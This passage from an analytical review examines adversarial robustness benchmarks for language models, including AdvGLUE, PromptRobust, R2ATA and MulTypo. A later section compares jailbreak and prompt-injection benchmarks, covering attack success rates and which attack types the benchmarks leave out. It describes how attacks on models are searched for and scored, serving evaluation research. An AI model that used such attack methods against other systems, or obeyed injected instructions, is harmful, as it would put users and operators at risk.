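ELECTRA had the best clean score of the group and one of the largest losses. These losses partly reflect differences in difficulty, because the human-written items have no clean counterparts in GLUE and some are harder. DeBERTa got 75% of the misspelled items right but only 23% of those from ANLI.

BERT did worse than random guessing on every task. Its low scores are partly a product of selection, since most of the items were chosen because another BERT model and its close relatives got them wrong.

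Training methods meant to improve robustness helped little. One of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3.

### GPT-4 and AdvGLUE++

In DecodingTrust, Wang, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the AdvGLUE test set without any task-specific training. GPT-4 averaged 78.4% with its best prompt and GPT-3.5 67.4%, while the top model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard had 65.8%. Compared with scores on unaltered items, GPT-4 dropped 9 to 10 points, GPT-3.5 dropped 10 to 14, and the leaderboard model dropped 27.

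Adding a warning to the prompt that someone might have tampered with the text made no significant difference to the models' accuracy. With the warning, however, GPT-3.5 gave answers outside the permitted options for 9.8% of altered items, compared with 2.6% of clean ones, often replying that the sentence was unclear. Some of its lost accuracy therefore comes from failing to choose an option rather than choosing the wrong one.

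Sentence-level attacks transferred best to GPT-4, with a success rate of 32%, compared with 20% for word-level attacks. But changing a single word in one review, from "experienced" to "skilled", reversed GPT-4's judgement of it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues suspected that the attacks were weak because they came from BERT-like surrogates, so they built AdvGLUE++ using three open chat models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. They ran five word-level attacks on these models. BERT-like models have a final layer that scores each label, but a chat model only predicts text, so they changed the search to minimize an objective based on the probability of each possible answer given the prompt.

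| Examples made against | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 78.2 | 67.4 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 59.0 | 50.4 |
| Alpaca-7B | 55.6 | 49.2 |

The most obvious explanation is that attacks built on chat models work better against other chat models. Alternatively, some of the gold answers may be wrong. The main account of how AdvGLUE++ was made doesn't describe a panel of annotators like AdvGLUE's, which rejected a large share of the word-level examples it reviewed.

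The QQP results make faulty labels a serious concern. On the examples made against Alpaca, GPT-4 scored 23% and GPT-3.5 25%, on a task with two possible answers. An attack could cause such low scores, but so could faulty labels, because replacing one word in a pair of duplicate questions can easily produce two questions with different meanings. The attack success rates that Wang, Chen and colleagues give for AdvGLUE++ don't show which explanation is right, because they equal one minus accuracy and so include items that the model might have got wrong in their clean form.

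### Results for newer models

AdvGLUE++ is still in use. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses three of its tasks and scores them by the drop in accuracy. The broadest recent results come from *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which tested 121 models on a range of safety and security measures, including both adversarial sets. The averages below weight the five tasks equally.

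| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| Gemma4-31B | 83.3 | 67.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 |

The paper's tables use shorter names such as "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5", but its appendix shows that the versions tested were mostly small and fast, and were last run in late 2025. The figures don't measure how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

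They also can't be compared with ELECTRA's 41.69. Deniz and colleagues used 576 AdvGLUE items, which is consistent with the public development set, not the 4,978-item test set. QQP would then have only 78 items, so a single answer would change its score by more than a point.

The bigger limitation is the lack of clean scores. Deniz and colleagues describe AdvGLUE as the clean condition and AdvGLUE++ as the perturbed one, but both sets are adversarial. The gap between the two columns therefore does not measure a drop from clean accuracy, and the table does not show how many of its AdvGLUE errors Gemini would also have made on the unaltered examples.

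The AdvGLUE++ results for RTE strengthen the suspicion that its labels are unreliable. All 20 models in the detailed results scored between 42% and 58% on this two-way task, close to chance, yet the same models scored between 78% and 96% on AdvGLUE's version. Unreliable labels seem at least as likely an explanation as a weakness shared by such different models. Low scores on AdvGLUE++ are weak evidence of fragility until people have relabeled a sample of its examples.

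Deniz and colleagues also report that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, sharply reduced robustness. Llama3.1-8B scored 56.9 on the two sets combined, but a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. They argue that distillation makes the model overconfident, so that small edits push it across a sharp boundary between answers. As evidence, they show that the two models' internal representations of 50 altered reviews have almost nothing in common.

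That explanation is hard to accept without clean scores. Guessing would get about half the answers right on most of these tasks, so a model that scores 2.6% is probably not giving answers in a form the scorer can recognise. Running the model on the clean items would show whether the edits contribute to the low score.

### Old surrogates and a public test set

AdvGLUE consists of examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. As newer models resemble those two less, scores can rise simply because the old attacks don't work on them. Wang, Xu and colleagues discuss the criticism that a model could top the ranking just by making different mistakes from BERT and RoBERTa.

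They reply that the transfer filter selects weaknesses that many models share. They point to ELECTRA, which had different pre-training and still scored below RoBERTa, a type of model used as a surrogate. The task scores make this less convincing. ELECTRA matched RoBERTa on SST-2 and beat it on QNLI and QQP, and its average was lower only because it did extremely badly on MNLI and RTE.

Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, argue that adversarial examples transferred from older models can't properly measure a newer model's robustness. Their method, PromptAttack, has the model under test write its own. The model receives an item, the gold answer and a type of edit, such as changing at most two letters, and must write a version that keeps the meaning but that it would misclassify. An automatic filter discards versions that stray too far from the original. On SST-2, PromptAttack's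 success rate against GPT-3.5 was 75.2%, compared with 33.0% for transferred examples.

Some of that increase may come from extra attempts, since PromptAttack can try several types of edit on one item and keep whichever works. The validity of the edits is also uncertain. In one successful attack, the model added a smiley face to a review that said the only enjoyable part was leaving the cinema, and GPT-3.5 then classified the review as positive. A smiley can signal sarcasm or soften a remark, and AdvGLUE sent cases like this to five annotators.

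PromptAttack also gives every model a different test. If one model has a lower attack success rate than another, it may be more robust, or it may just be worse at writing attacks. A fixed set of test examples avoids this problem. *Robustness Over Time* (2023), for example, uses AdvGLUE's items to compare successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Secrecy, as well as human checking, used to justify using a fixed test set. Developers had to submit their models to be scored on AdvGLUE's hidden test set, so they couldn't train on the answers. The last entry on the leaderboard dates from July 2022. The test set has been public on the AdvGLUE website, with detailed annotations, since 25 January 2024, so any model trained after that date may have seen the altered items and their gold answers. The GLUE development items they were based on were public from the start.

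The human checks have lasted better, since a label that four out of five readers accepted in 2021 is still good. A wrong answer on one of those items is therefore evidence of a weakness. A high score is much less informative, because the model may be robust, may have seen the items in training, or may differ from BERT, which the attacks targeted.

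## Adversarial instructions and tests of safety behaviour

AdvGLUE alters test items, but an attack can also alter the instruction they share. Suppose a hundred questions about planets come with the instruction "Answer with the letter of the correct option." If a synonym attack changes "letter" to "note", the model might start replying in full sentences. A scorer that accepts only a single letter would mark all hundred replies wrong, including those that name the right planet.

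Those hundred errors have a single cause, so they are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate failures. Adding questions would measure the effect of that one instruction more precisely, but measuring how the model performs under altered instructions in general requires more instructions.

### How PromptRobust searches for harmful edits

PromptRobust applies the kinds of attack used in AdvGLUE to instructions. Zhu and colleagues define the search as

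maximise Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y) over all edits δ in C

where the sum runs over the whole dataset, P is the original instruction, L is the loss and C is the set of permitted edits.

The search takes a lot of computation because every candidate instruction has to be run through the dataset. Zhu and colleagues report about 100 passes for each altered instruction, which comes to roughly 87,000 model runs for the 872 film reviews in SST-2. They therefore used samples of most datasets and never ran the search against GPT-4. Instead, they tested GPT-4 with the instructions that had worked on ChatGPT.

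For each dataset they wrote ten task-oriented instructions, which describe the task, and ten role-oriented ones, which tell the model to act as an expert or a translator. They tried each with and without three worked examples, and attacked only the three best-performing instructions of each type. This choice probably inflates the measured drop in accuracy. If ten wordings differ in accuracy, the best three are above average, and almost any rewording will tend to lower the score, even without an adversarial search. The effect is likely to be largest for models whose accuracy already varies widely. Vicuna-13B, for example, averaged 21% accuracy on clean SST-2 items, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

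### Four levels of edit

| Level | Attacks | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger, DeepWordBug | Typing errors inside words | "decide" → "deciRe" |
| Word | TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK | Words with similar meanings or uses | "provide your response" → "prescribes your rebuttal" |
| Sentence | StressTest, CheckList | Irrelevant text at the end | "and true is true", five times over, or a random string such as "LKF0FZxMZ4" |
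| Semantic | Translation | GPT-4 writes versions in six languages, and Google Translate turns them into English | Ten versions per language, including Chinese, Arabic and French |

The set C differs for each attack. TextFooler can use only substitutes whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.6 to the original word's, and the whole instruction must stay above 0.84 on an automatic measure of sentence similarity. For BERT-ATTACK and TextBugger, the sentence similarity threshold is 0.8. DeepWordBug can make up to 30 single-character changes, which is a loose limit for a short instruction.

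None of these edits should change the names of the permitted answers. If an attack changed "positive" to "positve", a model might copy the misspelling, and an exact-match scorer would reject a correct judgement. Words such as "positive" and "unacceptable" stay intact in the altered instructions that Zhu and colleagues print for their human check.

### Whether the instructions kept their meaning

PromptRobust's acceptance rate of at least 85% comes from five volunteers, who compared a sample of 100 altered instructions with the originals. The rate must be an average over many instructions, because five people's judgements of a single instruction can't produce 85%.

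The volunteers accepted a grammar instruction full of stray letters, which a reader can still follow. They rejected one that told the model to "pause between" two labels instead of choosing between them. But they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of "Resolve the following mathematical question associated with". This seems lenient, because the edit replaces "question" with "answer".

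Another of the benchmark's examples raises the same doubt. TextFooler changes "answer" to "address" in an instruction to calculate the answer to a mathematics problem. The two words have similar meanings as verbs, as in answering or addressing a question, but have little in common as nouns. A model that performs worse when told to calculate the "address" is responding reasonably to a bad instruction.

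Zhu and colleagues still found average performance drop rates of 29% for TextFooler and 31% for BERT-ATTACK after removing the instructions that the volunteers rejected. This filtering is only as reliable as the volunteers' judgements.

A further experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on AdvGLUE items under altered instructions, gives more reason for doubt. GPT-4 averaged 66.9% with a clean instruction, 10.7% with TextFooler's instructions and 24.6% with BERT-ATTACK's. On SST-2, where guessing would get about half the items right, it scored 2% and 0% under the two attacks respectively. GPT-4 had probably stopped giving one of the two expected labels, or the instruction had stopped asking for them, because a model that understood the task and merely found it harder wouldn't score so far below chance. In their error analysis, Zhu and colleagues found replies that gave neither label,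 including "None of the above choices".

### Results, and two versions of the headline

Zhu and colleagues tested eight tasks using 13 datasets. The first column of figures gives their published average for each attack, and the second gives the unweighted mean of their results across the 13 datasets.

| Attack | Level | Printed average drop rate (%) | Mean of the 13 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
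| TextBugger | Character | 21 | 26 |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 17 | 20 |
| TextFooler | Word | 31 | 34 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Word | 33 | 35 |
| CheckList | Sentence | 12 | 16 |
| StressTest | Sentence | 11 | 14 |
| Translation | Semantic | 22 | 29 |

Word-level attacks do the most damage in both columns. They were also found to distort meaning most easily, so the ranking of attacks may partly reflect how badly each one distorts the instruction.

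PromptRobust's figures differ between versions, so citations should name the version used. An earlier version reports 4,032 altered instructions and a 33% drop from word-level attacks. The July 2024 version reports 4,788 and gives the word-level drop as 39% in its introduction but 33% in its results.

The difference seems to come from adding one model, Llama2-13B-chat. The later version has 756 more instructions, exactly the number required to test one more model on nine datasets with seven attacks, four types of instruction and three instructions of each type. Llama2 was also very fragile, and including it raises the average of the models' word-level results, weighted by the number of datasets, from about 34% to about 40%. The printed averages were probably left over from the earlier version.

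The overall average depends heavily on which models are included. Average drop rates over all seven attacks were 69% for Vicuna, 51% for Llama2, 18% for ChatGPT, 13% for Flan-T5-large and 8% for UL2. Vicuna and Llama2 often did worse than chance even with clean instructions. Llama2, for example, averaged 15% on QNLI, which has two possible answers. Without these two models, the average drop from word-level attacks falls to about 23%.

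GPT-4's average drop rate was also 8%, but it was tested with instructions found by attacking ChatGPT, and attacks transferred weakly between models. BERT-ATTACK produced a drop rate of 34% when it searched against ChatGPT directly, but the instructions it found produced drops of only 5% on Flan-T5-large and 8% on UL2. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's apparent robustness may come from this weak transfer.

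Instructions with three worked examples had an average drop rate of 21%, compared with 33% to 34% for instructions without examples. This is probably because the examples show the model what the task is and which labels to use even when the instruction is garbled.

### The name PromptBench

Zhu and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2023 and called the benchmark PromptBench. They later renamed it PromptRobust, and PromptBench is now the name of a software library. *PromptBench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the library, which covers 12 tasks and 22 datasets. It includes the same four levels of attack, as well as methods for writing better prompts and generating new test items. A "PromptBench result" in a 2023 paper usually comes from the benchmark, but in later work it could come from any part of the library.

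### Later tests of altered instructions

All the models in PromptRobust date from 2023 or earlier. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-large. They used three datasets: SST-2, QNLI and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. For each, they took six instructions from the PromptBench library and attacked them with TextFooler and DeepWordBug. The attacks could not change the answer labels or common function words.

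Word-level edits again did more harm than character-level edits, with drop rates of 17.4% and 7.7% respectively. Both figures are well below those in PromptRobust for the same datasets. The choice of instructions and the search settings probably account for much of the difference. The newer model doesn't explain it, since Llama 3's drop rate was 19.2% and the older Flan-T5's was only 5.9%.

Agrawal and colleagues also had each model repair the instruction before following it. This reduced the drop caused by character-level edits to 1.6%, but the drop caused by word-level edits only to 13.0%. A model can recover "classify" from "clahsify", but a substituted word may leave no trace of the original. They also found that accuracy tended to fall more when the altered instruction was further in meaning from the original. Some of the measured fragility is therefore a reasonable response to instructions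 whose meaning has changed.

*Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) extended such attacks to GPT-4o and found that some parts of a prompt withstand them better than others. Evidence on the latest models comes mostly from tests that reword prompts without searching for adversarial wordings. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), for example, GPT-6 Astra's score for following robot instructions fell by 0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale when the wording changed.

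### Safety benchmarks

PromptRobust and safety benchmarks are both described as "adversarial", but they test for different failures. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) distinguishes edits that change an instruction's wording from attacks that change what the model is asked to do. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether a model can be made to comply with harmful requests.

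| | PromptRobust | Safety-attack benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour | Giving the gold answer | Usually, refusing |
| Failure | A wrong or unusable answer | Harmful compliance |
| Limit on the altered text | Its meaning should survive | Often none |
| Clean comparison | The same items under the original instruction | Sometimes none |
| How the tester decides | Comparison with the gold answer | A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model |
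| Usual score | Performance drop rate | Attack success rate |

A refusal lowers a model's score on PromptRobust but raises its score on a safety benchmark. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless, so safety scores should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

The lack of a meaning constraint also changes how testers verify that an attack succeeded. When a model misreads a garbled film review, the tester must check whether the garbling changed the correct answer. Harmful help is harmful however garbled the request, so the validity of a safety test depends instead on whether the judge can tell real compliance from a refusal, an evasive reply or an answer too vague to be useful.

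Small errors by the judge matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model complies in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge catches all 20 but also mistakes 5% of the 980 safe replies for compliance. The reported attack success rate would be 6.9%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

Tests of agents can sometimes check what the system did. Many use prompt injection, where the material an agent reads during a task contains instructions the user never gave. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), InjecAgent checks which function the agent called, AgentDojo checks the final state of a simulated environment, and BIPIA uses a language model as judge. AgentDojo and BIPIA also measure usefulness, but InjecAgent reports only attack success.

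*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which the success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the harmful action, but only about 53% of those also satisfied a second judge, so the final success rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%.

These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but a rate per attempt still can't be compared with the share of harmful requests for which some attack eventually succeeds.

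A low attack success rate can also result from unfinished runs. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of 3.2% on one measure because a spending limit cut its runs short. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but its usefulness fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. GPT-5 was more vulnerable (26.3%) than both the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%) and the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%), so neither age nor size reliably predicts a model's resistance.

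### What safety benchmarks leave out

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, audited which kinds of attack the public benchmarks cover. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 types. They placed these types in a grid, with four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the defence the attack gets past. The four goals are getting round safety training, taking control of tools, extracting private information and disrupting the service.

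The three main frameworks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four, all in the row for safety training, though two only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover the other two. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add none. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption, such as making a model run up enormous computing costs.

In Iyer and colleagues' grid, InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells, which contradicts their statement that the three main frameworks have no cells in common. HarmBench, the third framework, doesn't overlap with either.

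The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, although one cell contains 125 types of attack and five contain none. Weighting the cells by the number of types raises coverage to about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the number of published attacks reflects what researchers like to study, which may have little to do with danger. That is a fair objection, but equal weighting has a similar problem, since the number of cells depends on how the researchers drew the grid. Both figures can also overstate coverage, because a benchmark gets credit for a whole cell even if it tests only a few of the attacks there.

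The audit covers only six public benchmarks, and including others could only fill more cells. PromptRobust might fill one in the service disruption row, which includes attacks that degrade a model's performance by adding irrelevant text. PromptRobust's sentence-level edits do something similar.

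## Typing errors: random, realistic and adversarially chosen

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "much" is usually a single token. The misspelling "muxh" breaks into pieces that rarely appear together in the model's training data, so the model must infer the intended word from them and the context.

Typing errors are useful for comparing benchmarks because a tester can pick them at random, imitate the slips people make on a keyboard, or search for the ones that harm a model's performance most. R2ATA applies a search like TextBugger's to problems that require step-by-step reasoning.

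### How R2ATA chooses its errors

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, built R2ATA with an attack that needs access to the surrogate model's internal calculations. It works as follows:

1. Rank the question's words by gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in the numbers representing a word would affect the loss. Keep the highest-ranked words.
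2. Pick one of these words and one of its letters at random, and make a random error there. The error can be a neighbouring key ("the" → "thr"), a doubled letter ("jumps" → "juumps"), an omitted letter ("over" → "ovr") or an extra space.
3. Repeat step 2 to produce a batch of candidates, each one edit away from the current question.
4. Keep the candidate that makes the model most likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question."
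5. Start again from the edited question until it has the required number of edits.

The loss in steps 1 and 4 is

L = −log p(T | Q′)

where Q′ is the edited question and T is the refusal sentence. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable. One refusal sentence works as a target for every question, so the attack doesn't need the gold answer. But the target is indirect, because the benchmark scores accuracy, and the edit that pushes a model furthest towards refusing may not be the one most likely to cause a wrong answer. A search aimed directly at wrong answers might do more damage.

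The table shows the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, when the attack uses Mistral-7B itself to search for typing errors. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Dataset | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| BBH | 50.0 | 46.8 | 43.1 | 39.1 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 54.6 | 51.1 | 49.3 | 44.8 | 42.7 |

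Eight edits cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K by more than half. Mathematics may be especially sensitive to typing errors, but GSM8K was also the only dataset that Gan and colleagues tested without worked examples in the prompt. The BBH prompts included three examples and the MMLU prompts included five, all free of errors.

Nearly half of the edited words were nouns, and the search selected extra spaces more often than any other error. In one example, after "much" became "muxh", the model's attention (a measure of which words it draws on) moved away from "increased" and "by 150%". This single example doesn't establish how typing errors usually cause mistakes.

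Overlap between the edited and original questions is a poor measure of readability. Gan and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the edits because the overlap is more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in a question about beef jerky, the attack changed "jerky" to "jer kg", which a reader would certainly notice. GPT-4's accuracy is better evidence that the questions remain answerable. It still got 81% of a GSM8K sample right after eight edits, compared with 88% without edits.

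### Chosen errors against random ones

Gan and colleagues compared four adversarially chosen typing errors with two baselines. The first baseline uses the same four types of error but picks the words, letters and errors at random. The second is PromptBench's DeepWordBug attack on the instruction.

For Mistral-7B, the paper reports average accuracy drops of 11.9 points for chosen errors, 2.6 for random ones and 0.1 for PromptBench. The PromptBench figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because it covers only BBH and MMLU. It excludes GSM8K, which has no instruction to attack. The other two averages include GSM8K, where the chosen errors lowered accuracy the most. The table shows the drops, in percentage points, recalculated on matching datasets.

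| Model | Datasets | Chosen errors | Random errors | PromptBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All three | 11.9 | 2.6 | – |
| Mistral-7B | BBH and MMLU | 9.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | All three | 9.7 | 0.6 | – |
| Vicuna-33B | BBH and MMLU | 8.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-7B | All three | 8.3 | 0.3 | – |

The paper lists Gemma-7B's drop from adversarially chosen errors as 6.3, but its averages of 45.3 and 37.0 give 8.3. Mistral-7B's clean MMLU score also differs between this comparison (56.6) and the main results (54.6). Using the main results would raise Mistral-7B's average drop from 11.9 to 12.4, which doesn't change the conclusion.

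Chosen and random errors both fall in the question and come from the same dictionary, so the difference in loss comes from the selection. For Mistral-7B, chosen errors cause more than four times the loss that random errors do. For Vicuna-33B the ratio is about sixteen, even though the errors were chosen against Mistral-7B, but this ratio is unreliable because the random loss is only 0.6 points.

The PromptBench comparison changes both where the edits are made and how they are chosen. The clean worked examples probably also weakened the attack, as in PromptRobust. The 0.1-point loss therefore doesn't show that DeepWordBug is harmless.

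Adversarially chosen errors, when transferred, hurt GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5. Averaged over one, two, four and eight edits, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 3.5 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on each of the other two datasets, while GPT-3.5 lost between 5.8 and 8.5 points. Gan and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 understands text about as well as people do, but weak transfer could also explain the result, as with PromptRobust. They also tested only 100 questions per dataset and didn't run random errors on GPT-4 for comparison.

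### Imitating a keyboard

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, introduced MulTypo, a generator that imitates human typing in 12 languages. It doesn't consult a model when choosing errors. The tester sets an error rate, such as one error for every ten words, and MulTypo picks words at random with probability

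√(word length) ÷ sum of √(word length) over all words

so longer words attract more errors. Each error halves the word's chance of being picked again. The first letter is always safe, and the risk rises towards the end of the word.

MulTypo replaces, omits or swaps letters, each with a probability of 28.25%, or inserts an extra letter with a probability of 15.25%. A wrong letter must come from a neighbouring key in the same row of that language's keyboard. Two letters can swap only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, because such swaps happen when the hands get out of step. MulTypo would never turn "planets" into "plantes", since the left hand types both "e" and "t". Unlike R2ATA, which often edited the word "two", MulTypo leaves numbers alone, including number words such as "three", so that an error can't change the arithmetic.

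To check realism, Zhao and colleagues showed people 15 sentences with errors from MulTypo and 15 with errors from a naive generator that ignores keyboard layout. On average, English readers judged 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in all 12 languages except Arabic. Sentences from both generators looked less natural as the error rate rose.

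Realistic errors are also easier for models. Zhao and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on text with errors from MulTypo, the naive generator and Wikipedia's edit history. The table shows its accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems.

| Words with errors | Naive generator | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
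| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

MulTypo was the mildest of the three methods in 12 of 15 comparisons across five tasks and three error rates, although the paper describes its effect as generally lying between those of the other two. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which would make them harder for models to handle. If the other two methods also alter numbers, that could explain much of the gap in mathematics. MulTypo may therefore understate the effect of real errors, some of which fall on numbers.

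"Random" has different meanings in these two papers. The random baseline for R2ATA uses plausible keyboard slips and randomises only their type and location. The naive generator can replace a letter with any other letter, which often produces a typo nobody would make.

### Differences between tasks and languages

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were versions trained to follow instructions. They added typing errors to the test items and the worked examples, but not to the instructions. This may be why adding more examples raised accuracy without narrowing the gap between clean and altered text.

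How much accuracy fell depended heavily on the task. Qwen's accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual inference test, barely changed when 10% of words had errors. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, it fell from just over 50% to about 45%. On MGSM it fell from about 40% to about 27%, though only at the 70% error rate.

Larger models usually did better, but not always. At a 10% error rate, the performance drop rate fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma to 3.7% for the largest. For Qwen, it was 5.7% for both the smallest and the largest model and 8.2% for the one in between.

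Zhao and colleagues also conclude that models handle typing errors best in English and other languages written in the Latin alphabet. Their averages should be compared with care because not every language has every task. Greek has no mathematics task, which is the most sensitive to errors, and Bengali has no XNLI, which is the least sensitive. The table gives performance drop rates at a 10% error rate for the five languages that have all five tasks.

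| Language | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) | OLMo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |

Hindi does badly in all three families. English's advantage is less consistent, since Qwen lost slightly more in English than in Arabic. The effects of alphabet and amount of training data are also hard to separate, because models are usually trained on much more English, German and French than Hindi.

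Typing errors harmed translation less when models translated from English than when they translated into it. The errors were always in the source text, so this is further evidence that models recover misspelled English words more easily than misspelled words in many other languages.

Japanese requires a different typo generator because people usually type the sounds in Latin letters and software converts them into Japanese script. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of "sanka", the word for participation. Typing "sanak" instead produces a nonsensical mixture of characters, so one slip can garble a whole word.

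Across 11 models and 384 questions, wrong keys lowered accuracy by an average of 6.7 points and swapped keys by 4.7. Choosing the wrong word with the right pronunciation lowered it by only 0.4 points. One explanation favourable to the models is that the rest of the sentence usually made the intended word clear, as when a question about games consoles began "As of 2024, original sin" instead of "As of 2024, currently".

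Another of their edits, full-width conversion, is relevant to the explanation based on tokens. It replaces ordinary Latin letters and digits with wider versions that look similar but are different characters to a computer. Average accuracy stayed almost unchanged, which suggests that unfamiliar characters do little harm if the word is still recognisable. However, the edit doesn't change questions that contain no Latin letters or digits, and any such questions would also keep the average loss small.

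### Reasoning models and other recent tests

The available results don't show a clear benefit from writing out reasoning before answering, although doing so might give a model more chance to notice and fix a typing error. Three of the 11 models in the Japanese test were reasoning models based on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Wrong keys lowered their accuracy by an average of 8.4 points, compared with about 6 for the other eight models. The reasoning models had higher clean scores, so the performance drop rates were nearly equal, at 11.5% for the reasoning models and 10.9% for the others.

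Mibayashi and Ohshima limited these models to 1,024 output tokens. If a garbled question makes a model reason for longer, it could reach the limit before answering, and the scorer would count this as an error in understanding. One of the three models scored 74.0% with full-width characters and 70.3% without them. Since that edit shouldn't help, differences of a few points for a single model may be noise.

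Zhao and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models harder mathematics problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American school competition. Accuracy generally fell as the rate of typing errors rose, and the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was the most robust. Accuracy tended to fall more in Bengali and Russian than in English, German and French. There were only 60 problems per language, so each problem changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

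Kodavali and Singh found that typing errors don't always lower scores. With errors in up to half the words, accuracy on MMLU fell by as much as 10.6% for Phi-3.5-mini, but there was no clear trend on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the effect of the errors. Small models probably also have little accuracy to lose on such hard questions. None of the models they tested had more than 14 billion parameters, whereas Romanou and colleagues also tested the effect of typing errors on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

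### How often people mistype

The best measurements of typing errors come from experiments in which people copied sentences. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, studied 168,960 volunteers on physical keyboards. After making any corrections they wanted, the volunteers left an average of 1.17% of characters wrong, and 90% of them left fewer than 2.66%. On phones, the average was 2.34% among 37,370 volunteers, according to Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*

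Benchmarks usually count errors per word. If a word takes five characters and errors are independent, these averages imply errors in about 6% of words on keyboards and 11% on phones. These are probably overestimates, because errors cluster and one missing word counts as several wrong characters. MulTypo's 10% rate is therefore plausible for a phone user, but its 40% and 70% rates are stress tests.

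Text that people compose themselves may contain far fewer mistakes. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) found 0.77 spelling mistakes per 100 words in relationship advice written by people. Spelling counts can miss slips that produce another real word, and writers may take more care over advice than over a copying test. R2ATA's 37-word question about beef jerky would contain an average of 0.3 mistakes at the rate found in the advice, about two at the keyboard rate and about four at the phone rate, so eight edits are too many by any of these estimates.

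The mix of errors matters too. In their phone study, Palin and colleagues classified 55.6% of the remaining errors as wrong characters, 33.3% as omissions and 11.1% as insertions. R2ATA's tendency to add extra spaces doesn't match this mix. MulTypo is harder to compare because the phone study had no separate category for swapped letters.

Keyboard generators also leave out mistakes that come from not knowing the spelling. *NoiseQA* (2021) tried to separate these from keyboard errors in Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, and kept only 1,742 of 4,518 as likely keyboard errors. It excluded cases such as "recieve", which a writer may well believe is correct. Such common misspellings probably appear often in training data, so models may handle them more easily than rare slips.

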